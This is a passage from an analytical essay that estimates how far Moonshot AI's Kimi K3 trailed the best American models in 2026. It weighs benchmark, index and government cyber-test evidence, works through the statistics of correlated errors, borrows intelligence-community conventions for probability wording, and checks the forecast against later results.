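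Other tests suggested a longer lag. Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 months if one compares the two countries' trend lines. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 got about 39 percent right, while some American models got close to 90 percent. According to scaling01, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath.

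Kimi K3 was also clearly behind in the government cyber tests described in the first section. On average, it got only about halfway through the simulated network attack. UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the set of 41 software flaws.

The headlines were more triumphant than Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), which says that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and that users will notice the gap. Because Moonshot was admitting a weakness in its own model, parity was unlikely from the start. The announcement suggests that Kimi K3 belongs between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which would put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

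### Fixing the question

In this case, the analyst asks how long before July 16, 2026, an American company had first released to the public a model as good overall as Kimi K3. The broader question, "How far behind is China?", has too many answers to be useful. "Overall" means across several fields, including mathematics and cyberattack, rather than in whichever field made the news. The analyst uses only evidence available by July 31.

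Each of those choices affects the estimate. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi reasoned that the gap was at least three months because Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. That minimum holds only if a model counts as released when a few chosen partners can use it. If the public must have access, the argument has to start from Fable 5 in June, and the minimum falls to 1.2 months.

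The forward-looking question is how long after July 16 a Chinese company will release a model as good overall as the best American model the public could use on that day. On the ECI, that American model was Fable 5, at 160 points.

### Starting from earlier lags

Before examining Kimi K3, the analyst can make a starting estimate from how far behind earlier Chinese models were. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and early 2026 they trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's latest figures were eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. A starting estimate of 6.5 months is reasonable.

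The starting estimate, an average of past lags, should come down at most a little to allow for a shrinking gap, and an error of two months either way would cover that. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on December 3. But when Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 of the company's benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The apparent trend toward parity came from relying on a single index.

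### How much nine benchmarks are worth

An index that averages nine tests is much more reliable than one test if the tests' errors have unrelated causes. But if Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 for short programming tasks, for instance, the model's scores would overstate its ability on every test that contains them, and averaging those tests would not remove the error.

Suppose each of *n* tests gives an estimate of the lag that is off by a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

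(1/*n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

The first term in the square brackets comes from each test's own error, and the second from the *n*(*n* − 1) pairs of tests that share some error. The average of *m* unrelated tests would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated tests that the *n* related ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

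With nine tests and a correlation of 0.8, *m* = 9/7.4, or about 1.2. If one test typically misses by three months, nine independent tests would together miss by one month, but these nine would miss by about 2.7. Adding more tests would help little, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. At the same correlation, Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, or even a hundred, would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent tests.

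The 0.8 correlation is an assumption. At 0.5, the nine tests would be worth 1.8 independent tests, and at 0.2 they would be worth 3.5. An agency could estimate the correlation from earlier Chinese models by recording how far each public test score was from the held-out results, and whether the errors went in the same direction. It should not use the correlation between the scores themselves, since scores on two tests can rise together simply because better models do better on both.

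### Weighting the evidence

The table gives each group of evidence one line, so that a source with dozens of charts is not counted dozens of times. The weights and typical errors are illustrative and follow the rule that evidence counts for more when it would be harder for a weaker developer to produce.

| Evidence | Lag it implies, in months | Weight | Typical error, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
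| Earlier lags | 6.5 | 30% | 2 |
| Preliminary ECI score | 5.3 | 30% | 2 |
| Government cyber tests | 4 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Artificial Analysis' index and private office test | 1.5 | 15% | 3 |
| Moonshot's charts and Arena's front-end test | 0 | 5% | 5 |

Moonshot's charts get little weight, partly because of what they left out. By scaling01's tally, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyberattack, long documents or serious mathematics. The conditions also differed between models. According to its notes, Moonshot ran Kimi K3 with its own agent software on several programming tests and took some rivals' scores from elsewhere. On one long programming test, Fable 5 triggered a fallback, presumably to a weaker model, on 35 percent of the tasks. Moonshot disclosed all this, and the fallbacks may matter to a customer, but they make the best American model look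 worse than it is.

The Artificial Analysis index deserves more weight, since an outside company ran the tests. Its weakness is that, according to scaling01, 58 percent of it consisted of tests of agents and short programming problems, the skills Moonshot had emphasized. Before any ECI results were available, scaling01 used the index to predict an ECI score of 158.3 for Kimi K3. The preliminary score was 2.8 points lower. Epoch AI finds that the American frontier has been gaining 14 ECI points a year, so the index overstated Kimi K3's capability by about 2.4 months of progress relative to the ECI.

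Moonshot supplied some of the results behind the ECI score, so the score is not independent of the company. Its 90 percent range runs from 153.9, which would lengthen the lag by 1.4 months, to 158.2, which would shorten it by 2.3 months. FrontierMath has no separate line in the table because the ECI already includes it.

The rough estimate of a four-month lag in cyberattack capability comes from comparing Kimi K3 with other models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated level with Opus 4.6, a model that was five months old when Kimi K3 appeared. But Kimi K3 did much worse than the strongest American models. If those were the ones released in April, the lag was between three and five months.

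The weighted average is

0.30 × 6.5 + 0.30 × 5.3 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.15 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 4.6 months.

To turn this into a range, multiply each weight *w* by its typical error *s*. If every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the variance of the weighted average is

(1 − ρ) × Σ(*ws*)² + ρ × (Σ*ws*)².

Here Σ(*ws*)² is 1.24 and Σ*ws* is 2.4. If the errors were unrelated, the combined estimate would typically be off by 1.1 months, with an 80 percent range of about three to six months. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 1.9 months and the range is about two to seven months. The wider range is the one to report because the sources share some of Moonshot's scores and many of the same public tests.

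The index's low weight already allows for gaming, so also adding the two to four months that an earlier section suggested for a lag based only on public scores would count gaming twice. The addition would raise the index's lag from 1.5 months to between 3.5 and 5.5, which agrees well with the other evidence, but it would still be double counting.

### What changes the answer

Nobody should trust the 4.6 until they have seen how it moves when the weights change.

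| Weights | Best estimate, in months |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.6 |
| Artificial Analysis counts double | 4.0 |
| No weight on earlier lags | 3.7 |
| All five lines count equally | 3.5 |
| Only earlier lags, the ECI and cyber tests | 5.4 |
| 80% on Moonshot's charts and Arena | 1.0 |

The second and last rows shrink the other weights in proportion. Most reasonable disagreements move the estimate by about a month. The third row is for someone who thinks Kimi K3 broke the pattern, perhaps because it was almost twice as large as V4 Pro, and it still gives a lag of nearly four months. The lag falls to one month only if the analyst puts four-fifths of the weight on the evidence that Moonshot could most easily influence or that measures one popular skill.

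Several informed people reached similar figures by judgment. An essay by the commentator thezvi put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. It quotes Dean Ball, who worked at OpenAI, as finding Kimi K3 about equal to the best public models of early 2026 in programming, and cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the model's initial training was about eight months behind. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thought Kimi K3 was somewhat brittle in a way that suggested tuning for benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, as does Ball's employer, and these people had read the same benchmark results. Their opinions are therefore of some use as a check on the estimate, but they don't count as separate evidence for the table.

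### The forward-looking range

Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 by about 4.5 ECI points. At Moonshot's recent pace of 13.8 points a year, closing that gap would take 3.9 months. At the pace of Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese company, it would take 3.3 months. The trend for Chinese frontier models as a group was slower. Extending it gives a score of 161 in March 2027, which implies about 8.6 points a year from Kimi K3 onward. At that rate, matching Fable 5 would take 6.3 months. About five months is a fair central estimate.

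The scores could be off by several points. If the true gap was two points and Moonshot kept up its pace, a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in under two months. If the gap was seven points and progress followed the slower trend, matching it would take almost ten months. An illustrative 80 percent range is therefore two to ten months, or mid-September 2026 to mid-May 2027. This range is wider than the backward-looking one because it depends on a forecast as well as a measurement.

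### Putting the estimate into words

In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office had drafted it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He asked colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

American agencies now have to follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. Its 2015 version ties words to numbers.

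| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. A probability describes how likely the event is, while confidence describes how good the evidence is. For Kimi K3, an analyst might write: "It is very likely (about 90 percent) that Kimi K3 was more than two months behind the best public American models at its announcement. Our best estimate is four to five months. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the main index score is preliminary."

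Writing the numerical probability next to the verbal term is worth the slight awkwardness. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from international climate reports and found that they interpreted terms such as "very likely" as much closer to even odds than the official definitions. Including the numbers in the sentences reduced this gap. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) found that rounding a large set of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to a few broad categories, like those in the table, made them less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

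### How accurate such forecasts usually are

In the Canadian intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected, described earlier, events happened at rates close to the probabilities analysts had stated. This is evidence against the suspicion that forecasts stated as "90 percent" come true much less often than that. Events that analysts had called likely happened much more often than those they had called unlikely, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't.

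The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and those that mattered most to policy, where a mistake would embarrass them. Mandel and Barnes found that shifting the stated probabilities toward 0 or 100 percent made the forecasts substantially better. An analyst who widened the Kimi K3 range to "zero to twelve months" to be safe would be making the same error, and the estimate would be too wide to help anyone make a decision.

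Later work is less favorable to the analysts, but harder to interpret. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where employees bet on the same questions, and found that the market was more accurate. But the reports gave likelihoods in words, not numbers, so Stastny and Lehner had other readers guess the probabilities implied. Mandel replied in 2019 that it was too soon to draw a conclusion, because the readers' guesses may have added errors that the analysts never made.

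The Canadian forecasts concerned political and military events, which analysts had years of practice forecasting, so this evidence doesn't show how well anyone can forecast AI. Someone estimating AI lags should record every forecast and correct for over- or underconfidence only after enough of the outcomes are known. Until then, it is more honest to allow for uncertainty by using a correlation of 0.5 between the errors than to widen the range because it feels too narrow.

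### Observations that should move the estimate

An analyst who decides in advance what would count as a surprise is less likely to explain it away, as analysts did with the wall in the satellite images in the Curveball case. These are examples of what an analyst could have written down on July 31.

| Observation | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's full results put Kimi K3 above 158 | Shorten the lag by about two months |
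| Epoch AI's full results put it below 154 | Lengthen the lag by about a month |
| Kimi K3 matches GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private test PortBench | Shorten the lag, and give developers' charts more weight next time |
| Kimi K3 scores near GLM-5.2's 42 percent on PortBench | Lengthen the lag, and give them less |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks put it level with an April model | Shorten the cyber figure to about three months |
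| A Chinese model matches Fable 5 before mid-September | The forward-looking range was too long |
| No Chinese model has done so by mid-May 2027 | The forward-looking range was too short |

It was realistic to wait for the UK AISI test. Clark quotes the institute as saying it intended to run Kimi K3 on the same tasks as earlier open-weight models once K3's weights were public.

A new American model would increase America's current lead, but it should not change the backward-looking estimate, because that estimate concerns July 16. News coverage often confuses the two, so China seems to fall behind whenever an American company releases a model and to catch up whenever a Chinese company does.

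### What happened by December

By one later measure, the July estimate of a 4.6-month lag was too long, but the measured lag was within the estimated range of two to seven months. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' newer Progress Index, which the company designed for comparing models over time, and put Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. Using the July 16 announcement date instead gives a lag of 84 days, or 2.8 months.

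Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model, presumably Kimi K3, five points behind the best closed one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on September 1. At the frontier's usual pace, that gap is about 4.3 months of progress. Mozilla also calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete.

The judgment that Kimi K3 was more than two months behind is correct by the Progress Index and the ECI, but wrong by the Intelligence Index as it stood in July, which gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, a 90 percent forecast gets 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it proves false. An analyst who doesn't name the deciding measure in advance can later pick whichever gives the better score.

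The forward-looking estimate was also somewhat too long. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the further-trained version of Kimi K3, on October 23. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level no public American model had reached until Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on September 1. Moonshot therefore took at most 3.3 months to pass every model that was public in mid-July, compared with the central estimate of five months.

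Whether it had passed them *overall* is less clear, because the improvement was uneven. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Artificial Analysis' results. The score rose from 13 to 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through computer tasks, but only from 47 to 52 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 23 to 25 on a test of physics research. In Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a long programming test but trailed Astra by 30 points on scientific computing.

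By the autumn, an analyst could find an index to support almost any story.

| When | Measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing |
|---|---|---|
| October | Intelligence Index | 55 points, fourth overall, about 3 behind the leader |
| November 4 | Progress Index | 64 days behind |
| December 3 | Progress Index | 337 points against 368, or 93 days behind |
| Early December | Intelligence Index | 46 to 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leaders |

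The three-point gap comes from Artificial Analysis, as reported by the Chinese news site ifeng. The December figures for the Intelligence Index come from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which doesn't explain why a model whose weights hadn't changed lost eight or nine points. The most likely reason is a change in the index's tests. The tests had changed before. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, but Franzen lists it at 44 in October, by which time Artificial Analysis was using ten tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0.

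Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader on the old tests and about 14 behind on the new ones. New American models account for part of the wider gap, but Kimi K3 scored 13 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it was probably weaker at hard computer tasks than the July index suggested. This supports giving that index a modest weight, although the Progress Index suggests that 15 percent was too little.

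The two Progress Index figures are consistent because Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed the same for 29 days, which added 29 days to its lag. The comparison with July has to use the lag at announcement, which was 52 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 84 for Kimi K3. By that measure, China had gained about a month on the United States, even though its best open-weight model was further behind on December 3 than Kimi K3 had been at release.

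December 3 was also the date on which Dborin's straight line reached zero, but the lag on the Progress Index that day was three months. Dborin used a different index, but the Intelligence Index showed no parity either. The flat average of just under five months was closer, though still too high by almost two months.

One case can't validate a method. An analyst who already knows the outcome can also unintentionally choose weights that fit it. So a proper test would be a series of estimates, published with their weights before anyone knows the answers.

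### One range, different decisions

Suppose a team that defends hospital networks wants to finish its repairs before a Chinese model matches Fable 5, and finishing a month late would do it four times as much harm as finishing a month early. By the rule in the section on how estimators mislead themselves, the team should choose a date with only a 20 percent chance that the Chinese model arrives sooner. If the chances are spread smoothly across the forward-looking range of two to ten months, that date is a little under three months away, so the team should aim for early October even though the central estimate is mid-December.

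A finance ministry deciding when to pay for an expensive emergency computing program might lose more by starting too early than too late. If starting a month too early costs four times as much as starting a month too late, it should plan on nearly eight months. An agency with the opposite costs can use the same estimate and plan on a different number without either being wrong about China.

Some decisions depend on a threshold instead of a date. Axios noted that tougher safety rules could slow American developers just as China was speeding up. Suppose a government could let its developers skip a month of safety testing, and that this would help them stay ahead only if the rival were less than a month behind. The July estimate puts the chance of that at about 3 percent, so skipping the tests would make sense only if staying ahead were worth more than 33 times what the tests protect. An official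 who had read that the lead was gone, and put the chance at 50 percent, would skip the tests if staying ahead were worth more than twice what they protect.
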